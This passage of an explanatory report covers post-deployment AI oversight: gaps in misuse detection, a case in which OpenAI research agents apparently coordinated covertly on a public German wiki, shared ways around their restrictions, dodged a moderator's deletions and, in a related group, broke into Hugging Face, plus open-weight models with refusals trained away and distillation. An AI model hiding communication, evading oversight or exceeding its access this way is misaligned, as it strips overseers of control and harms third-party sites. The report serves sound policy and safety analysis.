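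These reports prove that monitoring finds some serious misuse, but they don't show how much it misses. In the illustrative example, the company could truthfully announce 81 catches, but an outsider could not tell whether that was out of 100 or 10,000. If the number doubled the next year, the reason might be more misuse, better detection or more users.

Even the company would find it hard to measure what its classifier misses. About 10 harmful conversations remain among the 9.95 million that the first classifier passed. The company would have to read about 2.6 million of these, chosen at random, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one harmful conversation. Planting test conversations and counting how many the classifier catches takes less reading, but it measures the detection rate only for the kinds of misuse that the testers thought of.

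Reports about agents that misbehave on their own have the same limitation. For METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an AI agent searched public documents for cases, leaving out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The collection includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. The difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's counts may only reflect how much each company published, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

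Misuse that people spread over many accounts is particularly easy to miss. The group in Anthropic's espionage case had divided its work into small tasks that each looked innocent. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time would find little, so the company has to connect the conversations, for example by noticing that several accounts behave alike. This requires more data about every user and creates new false alarms, since colleagues in the same office also behave alike. If the work is spread over several companies' models, no single company has enough of the record to connect them. The companies could warn each other, but only by sharing information about customers they merely suspect.

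### OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki

In May and June 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI left thousands of messages on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that anyone could edit. The agents were working on timed web-research tasks of the kind companies use to train and test models, and they had found that they could pass answers to one another by editing a public page. They also exchanged ways around OpenAI's restrictions. No customer was involved, so this was not misuse, and the agents were not a released product. But the case is a useful test of monitoring because the company that most needed to know what the agents were doing also controlled them and the systems they ran on.

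Most of the dates below come from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) and Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the first post |
|---|---|---|
| 24 May | The agents begin posting on DSEwiki | 0 |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and deletes them | 9 |
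| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits in a week | 23 |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network start to browse the site | 28 |
| 22 June | The editing stops | 29 |
| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits appears, on a different topic | 38–39 |
| Late August | Outside researchers find the messages | about 95 |
| 4 September | The researchers publish, and Reuters reports the story | 103 |
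| 5 September | OpenAI publicly acknowledges the incident | 104 |

The published counts differ, mainly because they cover different things. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) reported more than 15,000 edits to DSEwiki. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 there, which is compatible, and about 18,000 in total including posts on other sites. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* places all the messages on DSEwiki, but SiliconANGLE is probably right about the split because it names some of the other sites. The activity on DSEwiki lasted just under six weeks. The duration is closer to the "two months" in some headlines only if counted from 11 May, when agents left test edits on another wiki.

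The German wiki's moderator noticed the OpenAI agents after nine days. Someone at OpenAI had very probably noticed by 21 June, since visitors from its network were browsing the site like human readers and the editing stopped a day later. These dates contradict Stanciuc (2026), who wrote in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed until late August. In its first public statement, OpenAI did not give the date it learned of the activity, so its detection lag of 28 days is an estimate based on outside evidence. It is also unclear whether an automatic monitor, an employee or a complaint alerted the company.

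The moderator detected the problem early but could only delete pages. The agents made backup copies and, because the moderator was deleting in alphabetical order, gave them names at the end of the alphabet. OpenAI could stop the agents, but apparently did not learn of the posts until much later. About three-quarters of the edits on DSEwiki came in the week beginning 16 June, two weeks after the moderator's first clean-up. If the moderator had known whom to tell, and the right person at OpenAI had read the message, the company might have prevented most of them. Some agents called themselves "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5 per cent of the edits came from the network addresses of Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. But a volunteer cleaning up what looked like spam had little reason to suspect an AI company.

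The burst of edits on 1 and 2 July suggests that whatever happened on 22 June did not fully fix the problem, or that nobody had checked whether other agents were doing the same thing. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its legal team discouraged investigation. On 19 July, four weeks after the first visits to DSEwiki from its network, OpenAI discovered that a different group of its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents had also been using a shared message board.

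OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. It regarded the wiki posts as misalignment, a model's failure to follow its developers' intentions. It had historically treated misalignment as a research question to write up in technical publications. The review step failed here, or at least produced a strange result. The public learned of the posts from outsiders, 75 days after the first visits from OpenAI's network. Reuters' sources said officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the break-in. OpenAI answered that it had acted in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents.

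The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not tell reporters when it had arrived, according to Nolan. The law may not have helped much anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that messages on a dormant wiki do not fit neatly into the European categories of serious incident. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary procedure for investigating and disclosing such behaviour, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months. This is a real improvement on silence, but outsiders still depend on OpenAI to decide what to report.

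Outsiders soon found more signs of agent activity. Within hours of the first report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an AI researcher in Germany, gave the published messages to an AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and phrases. By 10 September, a group of volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, much of the evidence was unconfirmed, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. The original researchers added ten sites to their own report. Fortune (2026) quoted one of them, Cormac Slade Byrd, on signs of agent activity before and after the period they had first described.

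The volunteers have the same difficulty as companies do with misuse spread over several services. Someone who looks after one small website sees five strange posts and deletes them as spam. Only someone who compares many sites and already knows what to look for can see the pattern. Detection is also easier if the evidence survives. The researchers could rebuild the deleted DSEwiki pages because a moderator's deletions had not erased the site's edit history.

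Public databases of incidents could bring such cases together, but their entries need checking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists this case in its incident monitor as *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026). The entry's summary, which is labelled as AI-written, dates the episode to spring 2024, two years too early, so anyone using the monitor to count incidents by year would put this one in the wrong year.

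### A proposal to connect the records

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) proposes that governments help connect three kinds of scattered information: where companies have built models into products and how much people use them, how people use particular applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. It draws on how other industries already share such information and suggests specific data that governments could collect.

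The records need to be connected because each means little alone. Suppose that hospitals report 20 wrong doses from a chatbot that answered 2 million dosing questions, and 10 from another that answered 100,000 in the same period. The second has half as many reported errors but ten times the rate. Only the companies know the number of questions, only the hospitals know about the errors, and only health records could show whether patients were harmed. Connecting them could also reveal harm that no individual would recognise as an incident, such as slightly worse prescribing across thousands of clinics.

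Privacy is the most serious objection to linking records, because a file that connects a doctor's question to a patient's later treatment is more sensitive than either record alone. Removing names may not be enough, because Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user. Governments could ask for totals instead, such as the number of dosing questions per month. They could use totals to calculate an error rate, but not to establish whether a particular answer harmed a particular patient.

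The other objection is cost. Developers would have to count uses in a standard way, hospitals would have to file reports, and a public agency would need staff who can interpret the results. Rao and colleagues quote a warning that many US agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms. The paperwork would be hardest on small companies. These are good reasons to start with usage totals and incident reports in a few fields where errors are dangerous, such as medicine, rather than with every chatbot.

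Usage counts would not have revealed the agents on DSEwiki, because the agents were not part of any product. A government would have had a record of them only if OpenAI or the wiki's moderator had reported them.

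## What control remains once a model can be downloaded or copied?

OpenAI could stop its agents on DSEwiki because they ran on machines it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up this ability. Bengio and colleagues call such releases irreversible, since anyone can copy the files and nobody can recall every copy. Several ways of limiting harm remain, but nearly all of them act on websites, companies or people and don't change saved copies of the model.

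### How publication ends the developer's control

If the clinic downloads an open-weight chatbot, it receives a set of files, perhaps 20 gigabytes, and can run the model on its own computer without an internet connection. A doctor's question then travels between machines in the building and never passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can't enforce its account bans, rate limits or filters.

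The developer also receives no usage logs, so someone could use the model to write a thousand fraudulent emails without alerting the developer.

Updates are also optional. A clinic may delay installing corrected weights because they might break software it built around the old version, and someone who chose the model because of the fault won't install them at all.

Users can also change the weights. A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and the effects of that training are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. Further training can weaken or remove the refusals and leave most of the model's abilities intact. Until late 2025 this took some expertise. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, links a jump in the number of newly altered models published to an automated tool that came into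 use in November 2025. People published about 89 a month before then and about 338 a month afterwards. The survey also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74 per cent of unsafe requests.

Removing a model's refusals makes it more willing to help with harm but does not add knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI tested versions of its open-weight gpt-oss models after further training for harmful purposes, and reported that they did not reach its threshold for high capability. This result is reassuring about two models from August 2025, but OpenAI was testing its own product, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which users find harder to undo than refusals.

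Someone who stole the weights of a hosted model would have the same freedom as someone who downloaded published weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

### Measures that still work

The table tests the remaining measures against a copy that someone has already saved on a private machine.

| Measure | Who applies it | What it can achieve | Effect on the saved copy |
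|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from hosting sites | The site | New users have more trouble finding the model | None |
| Licence terms | The developer, through a court | Companies with a reputation and assets may obey | None, unless the developer finds out about the breach and who committed it |
| Rules for cloud providers | Cloud companies and governments | Providers can shut down copies on rented computers | None while the owner uses their own hardware |
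| App-store rules | The store | The store can remove products built on the model | None, because the model runs without the app |
| Prosecution | Police and prosecutors | Punishment may deter others | Police can seize the machine, but only after tracing harm to its owner |
| Defences at the target | Hospitals, banks, laboratories and others | Attacks fail more often, whichever model the attacker used | The copy still runs, but does less damage |

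Rules for cloud providers matter most for very large models, because the strongest open-weight models need computers that few people own. But 41 per cent of the entries in 10a Labs' survey had between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is small enough to run on many laptops.

Bengio and colleagues list defences that work even if nobody finds the copied model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. A second login step protects an account even if someone has stolen its password with an AI-written email, and offline backups let a hospital recover from extortion without paying. They caution that there is little evidence on how well such defences work against AI-enabled harm. The clinic's pharmacist is a similar defence.

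Some victims cannot protect themselves in advance. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image made on a stranger's laptop can only ask websites to remove it and the police to find whoever made it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, but a prosecution starts after publication. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* mentions steps by the European Union and the United Kingdom to ban "nudify" apps. Such a ban makes misuse less convenient and may deter many casual users, but a determined user can still run the underlying model directly.

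### How many altered models there are

10a Labs searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords in several languages, went through everything 15 prolific publishers had posted, and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. The search found 3,471 original models with their refusals removed, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. The compressed copies matter because they run on ordinary computers. No human checked the sorting, so the error rate is unknown.

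*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had identified 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, which had flagged only 16.5 per cent of the 11,598. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted image models intended to depict identifiable people. In *Monet* (2026), Wang, Xu and Lin searched eight sites for models whose descriptions advertised a use that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. They used software to label models as harmful, and when two people checked random samples, about 88 per cent of those labels were right.

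| Study | What it counted | Number | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Language models without refusals, on Hugging Face | 11,598 | 15,461 on average |
| 10a Labs | The same, separating originals from compressed copies | 3,471 originals, 8,164 copies | Not counted |
| *Deepfakes on Demand* | Image models of identifiable people, mostly on the site Civitai | Over 34,000 | Over 15 million in total |
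| Wang and colleagues | Image models advertised for prohibited or restricted uses | 23,947 | 8,801 on average |

These numbers cannot be added together, because the studies overlap and define their subject differently. Wang and colleagues' category is especially broad. About three-quarters of the models were for sexual content, much of which is legal in many countries, and 38 per cent infringed intellectual property, for instance by reproducing cartoon characters. But 1,105 models involved minors in sexual contexts and 935 imitated real people.

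The averages are also misleading. Wang and colleagues' figures imply about 209 million downloads, but one model accounts for 19 million of them, and over 90 per cent come from CivArchive, a site that lists models hosted elsewhere. Since the study counted copies on different sites separately, it may have counted some downloads twice. Downloads don't measure the number of users either, because one company's server may fetch the same file every day, while copies shared on memory sticks aren't counted. The evidence is enough to establish that altered models are plentiful and popular, but not how many people use them to do harm.

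Three accounts produced 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so a hosting site could slow the supply of new copies by acting against a few accounts. One of the three, with 936 models, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

### Models that came back

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate 90 minutes of conversation in up to four voices. Eleven days later it removed the code, explaining on the project's page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It also withdrew the largest version of the model.

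A user called aoi-ot had uploaded a complete copy of that version to Hugging Face on 4 September, the day before Microsoft's announcement. AEmotion Studio now offers that copy in *VibeVoice*, a set of supporting files for another piece of software, along with the missing code, which other volunteers had saved. *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* is another copy, converted to work with a popular software library. Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute it, and AEmotion Studio points out that the licence remains in force.

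To guard against misuse, Microsoft had added a spoken disclaimer and an inaudible watermark to the model's output, and it logged requests to look for abuse. AEmotion Studio describes all three safeguards as part of the weights and says its copy preserves them. The claim about logging cannot be right, because only the machine running the model can record requests, and Microsoft has no connection to the machines running these copies.

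In May 2025, Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors and new legislation, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. This shows that payment companies can sometimes get a hosting site to act when complaints have not. But users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers at the University of Zurich had counted at least 50,000 deletions, so roughly one in ten of the deleted models was known to have reappeared on Hugging Face.

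The users also built a website where people could look up a deleted model by its old name or its hash, a code calculated from a file's contents. Hosting sites could use the same hashes to block re-uploads, and Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share them. This would block only exact copies, because any change to a file produces a different hash.

Some models remain available in archives after they disappear from the site that first hosted them. Wang and colleagues found that 997 (12 per cent) of the 8,318 models they collected from CivArchive had been banned on Civitai but were still accessible. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied models that people shared on the forum 4chan for making fake nude images. Nearly all the links led to one archive, and 63 per cent of the models there had disappeared from their original site at least once. The second figure is probably higher because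 people on 4chan have most reason to link to an archive when the original has gone. Neither figure measures how many banned models survive overall, because a model that vanished completely would not be in an archive.

### Who can enforce a licence

Licences can forbid uses that a developer cannot prevent. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found that 12.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face had a type of licence that restricts use, while 61.5 per cent had ordinary open-source licences. The licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma forbid defamation and harassment, for example, while those for Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi have no such clauses. VibeVoice's documentation ruled out impersonating someone without consent, but its MIT licence has no such condition, so someone who cloned a voice to commit fraud would have broken the law without breaching the licence.

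Outsiders can see some licence breaches when a company builds a model into a public product. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of 1.6 million models with those of 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 per cent of the cases where a project used a model, the project's licence dropped restrictive terms that came with the model. People who use the software may never learn that the restrictions existed.

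Large companies neglect even simple licence requirements. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets published by well-known organisations under permissive licences. Only 7 included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. A missing notice does little harm, and the study did not measure forbidden uses. But if companies often ignore terms that anyone can check in a minute, there is little reason to expect better compliance with terms on how people use a model on a private machine.

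Normally, only the party that granted a licence can sue to enforce it. Someone harassed with a Llama model is not a party to Meta's licence and would need some other legal claim. Meta would have to discover the breach, identify the user and decide that a lawsuit was worth the expense, even though the harm fell on someone else. The Llama 3 licence sends disputes to courts in California, whose judgments are hard to enforce against an anonymous user or a company with no assets in the United States.

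Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process sets the numbers. If copyright does not apply, the developer has to rely on contract law, and someone who got the file from a re-upload may never have agreed to a contract. Even a developer that wins in court cannot verify that the loser has deleted every copy. Licences therefore work best on established companies, which have lawyers who read them and a reputation to protect.

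### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights private does not fully prevent copying. In distillation, a company sends many questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's abilities, but it does not come with the filters and account checks that surround the original.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of exchanges since late 2024. They accept that distillation is a legitimate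 technique, but object that the companies evaded regional restrictions and broke the American developers' terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and neither offers its service in China.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) provides further evidence that the practice is common. It carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. The agencies' larger claim, that distillation forms the core of the companies' AI development, is much harder to check. Some of their dates are also inconsistent. They write that DeepSeek took data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of source models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September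 2025.

China's government rejected the accusations the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called them unfounded and credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. The commerce ministry instead defended distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use. It said the accusations lacked a legal basis and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, makes a related objection from the American side, that Washington calls it fair use when US companies train on the world's writing but an attack when Chinese companies train on US models' answers. The comparison is fair, although OpenAI's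 customers have signed a contract with the developer and authors whose books end up in a training set usually have not.

Every step of enforcing a ban on distillation is difficult. A billion tokens spread over a million exchanges averages about a thousand tokens each, the length of a long ordinary answer, so individual requests need not look suspicious. The agencies describe subscriptions shared by whole teams, software that switches to another route when a developer blocks one, and resellers that hide customers' details. The developer may therefore have a contract only with a reseller, not with the company copying its model. Closing an account stops further copying through it, but the company keeps the answers it has collected. Once the company has trained a new model on those answers, an outsider would struggle to prove which of the model's abilities came from them.

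Developers can make copying less rewarding. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful as training data. But an honest customer flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without warning, and that should not happen to a clinic asking about doses. Anthropic made a less troubling change in October 2026, when it stopped customers from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). Members of Congress from both parties have proposed federal guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance might help developers recognise a campaign that targets several of them, but it would not bind companies in China.

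Distillation also weakens the distinction between hosted and open-weight models. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so an ability that one company restricts with filters can appear some months later, in a weaker form, in a model that anyone can download.

### The case for publishing weights

The inability to recall a downloaded model protects users as well as exposing them to risk. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost access within hours. A clinic running a downloaded open-weight model would have kept it, whatever the developer or a government decided. The clinic could also avoid a forced change like the one that upset GPT-4o's users.

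Bengio and colleagues give further reasons for openness. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries build on that work, for example by adapting a model to a language that large developers neglect. Researchers can examine an open-weight model far more closely than one they reach over a network, so they are more likely to find its flaws. They may still miss some, and the flaws they find remain in the copies people have already downloaded. Competition is another benefit. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says American companies adopt Chinese open-weight models for their cost, customisation and near-frontier performance.

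Supporters of open release also argue that regulators should count only the risk a new model adds to the harm people could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. If a criminal can get equally good help elsewhere, blocking the release hinders researchers but not the criminal. Anthropic made a similar argument in the Fable 5 dispute, objecting that weaker models could find the vulnerabilities at issue.

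The principle is sound, but it is easy to misapply. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can accumulate, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release makes a certain kind of attack 2 per cent more likely to succeed than the last, each increase looks harmless, but after 20 releases the attack is 49 per cent more likely to succeed (1.02^20). A fair comparison would also have to include the loss of control when a model is published, even if a hosted model already has the same dangerous ability. The host can withdraw its model or filter its answers once people discover the danger, but nobody can do that to the published one.

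The argument shaped US policy. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on open models that President Biden had requested. The NTIA weighed the marginal risks and benefits of models with openly available weights, those beyond what closed models and other technologies already present. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open-weight models at that time, but recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

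The US government has broadly followed the first half of that advice. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases. Zhou reports that by October 2026 the government had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation. It was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American alternatives.

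In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. It compared the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it. Inspectors could find a Huawei antenna on a mast, but they would probably have to ask a company whether its software contains an open-weight model, and the company may not know.

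## What can an organisation enforce when it uses AI bought from someone else?

Most hospitals, banks and ministries that buy AI control how their staff use the product, while the vendor controls the model and most of the information about it. The buyer can decide who uses the software and when to switch it off, even without knowing which model it contains.

### What the customer can do alone

Suppose a hospital buys a hosted chatbot for its staff. The hospital can send every request through a gateway, a server it runs between its staff and the vendor. When a doctor asks a question, the gateway checks the doctor's account, removes the patient's name, forwards the rest and stores a copy of the question and the answer. The hospital can also act within minutes, without the vendor's permission, to limit the chatbot to pharmacists and senior doctors, block questions about children's doses, or shut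 down the gateway.

The hospital also decides which data and tools the chatbot can reach. If the chatbot can only read laboratory results, a doctor still has to type the prescription and may notice that the dose is wrong. If the hospital lets the chatbot write to the prescribing system, the chatbot can enter a wrong dose itself. The hospital can withdraw that permission by cancelling the chatbot's credentials, the digital keys it uses to access other systems.

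A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If the maker of the hospital's records software adds a button that summarises a patient's notes, the software may send those notes from the maker's servers to a model, bypassing the gateway. A doctor who types a question into a phone also bypasses it.

Other controls depend on the vendor. Only the vendor, or the developer whose model it resells, can change the model or find out which version and hidden instructions produced an answer. The hospital's log might record that the chatbot recommended half the correct dose, but not why. The hospital also relies on the vendor to tell it when another customer has found the same fault, and practitioners told NIST that companies share little of this kind of information.

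The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) depended on its vendor in this way in 2025, when Claude refused some of its staff's requests. The agency was using Anthropic's general commercial model instead of the government version, and needed Anthropic and its partners to adapt the model to its work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records no complaint from the CDC about how Anthropic handled the problem. A small clinic with the same problem might have waited much longer.

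### Why an approved system may not stay the same

A chatbot that the hospital tested in January may behave differently by June under the same name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March version was right 84 per cent of the time and the June version 51 per cent, about as good as guessing. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent. The cheaper GPT-3.5 improved on the prime-number test over the same months.

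Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but its abilities had not necessarily declined. The June version, for example, had started to add formatting marks around its code, which stopped even correct code from running. This is a fair correction to headlines about the model getting stupider, but a bank whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would still have had a broken system. Those models are long obsolete, but vendors still update products without renaming them, as happened with the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

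A customer can look for such changes by asking the same questions every week. Suppose the hospital has 200 dosing questions with known answers, the chatbot normally gets 90 per cent right, and the hospital investigates whenever the score falls to 171 or lower. If each answer is independent of the others, an unchanged chatbot will still trigger an investigation in about 3 per cent of weeks. Each weekly test has a 98 per cent chance of catching a fall to 80 per cent accuracy, but only about a one in six chance of catching a fall to 88 per cent. The hospital can therefore detect a serious deterioration by itself within a week, but a small one could go unnoticed for months, and the test would not identify the cause of either.

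New features can also make an approval out of date. A vendor might add web search or a memory of past conversations and switch it on for everyone. The model's answers to the 200 questions could stay the same while patients' details start going to a search company.

Staff also find new uses. A hospital may approve a chatbot for drafting letters and discover a year later that doctors ask it about doses. The gateway's log would reveal this if someone read it, but it would not reveal the use of tools that the hospital never approved. Surveys suggest that such use is common:

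- Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Almost half of the employees who used AI at work said they had done so in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive company information into free public tools. A majority had hidden their use of AI.
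- Microsoft commissioned a survey of about 2,000 UK employees from the polling company Censuswide in October 2025. In it, 71 per cent said they had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work, and 51 per cent did so every week.

The two surveys measure different things, since an employee can break a policy with an approved tool. Both sponsors also have a commercial interest, because KPMG advises companies on AI and Microsoft sells an approved alternative to the consumer tools. People may also under-report behaviour that could get them into trouble. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but an organisation that assumes its staff use only approved tools is probably wrong. Blocking the popular chatbots on the office network helps a little, though some people will use their phones instead. A good approved tool gives staff less reason to do this.

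### When human review works

Many organisations require a person to check the model's output. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 such policies. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, because they defer to bad advice and sometimes override good advice. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a reviewer reassures the public and shifts blame from the agency and the vendor to a junior official.

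Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of review works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted it. Much of Green's evidence concerns algorithms that score people, such as defendants awaiting trial, so it does not automatically apply to a pharmacist checking a chatbot. But more recent experiments in medicine have had similar results.

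*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

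People trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The group whose recommendations contained no errors scored 85 per cent. The other group, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases, scored 73 per cent.

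Both experiments included far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so they don't measure how many patients automation bias harms. They may understate how often a reviewer misses an individual error, because someone who has approved 300 correct doses in a row has less reason to check the next one carefully than a volunteer in an experiment.

Human review can still improve decisions. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are better at the task can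 tell when to overrule the AI. A specialist renal pharmacist may therefore be a useful check on the doses a chatbot suggests, while a newly qualified doctor may add little. As models improve, fewer people will be able to provide that check.

An organisation can also have staff make their own decision before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other designs that make people think before they accept a suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simply showing an explanation did. But participants liked them least, so a hospital that lets staff choose their own settings will probably lose the benefit.

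A reviewer also needs information that did not come from the model, enough time, and the authority to reject the model's answers. If a pharmacist takes two minutes to calculate a dose independently, 200 checks take nearly seven hours. A hospital that assigns one pharmacist 1,000 answers a day therefore can't have them all checked this way, even if its policy requires review. The hospital can test how well its review works by inserting known wrong doses into a test queue and counting how many the pharmacist catches.

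### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has far more bargaining power than a hospital, and its dispute with Anthropic shows how it tried to control a model it had bought. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a national-security version, through other companies' platforms. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

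In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

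Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formalised it on 3 March under two laws.

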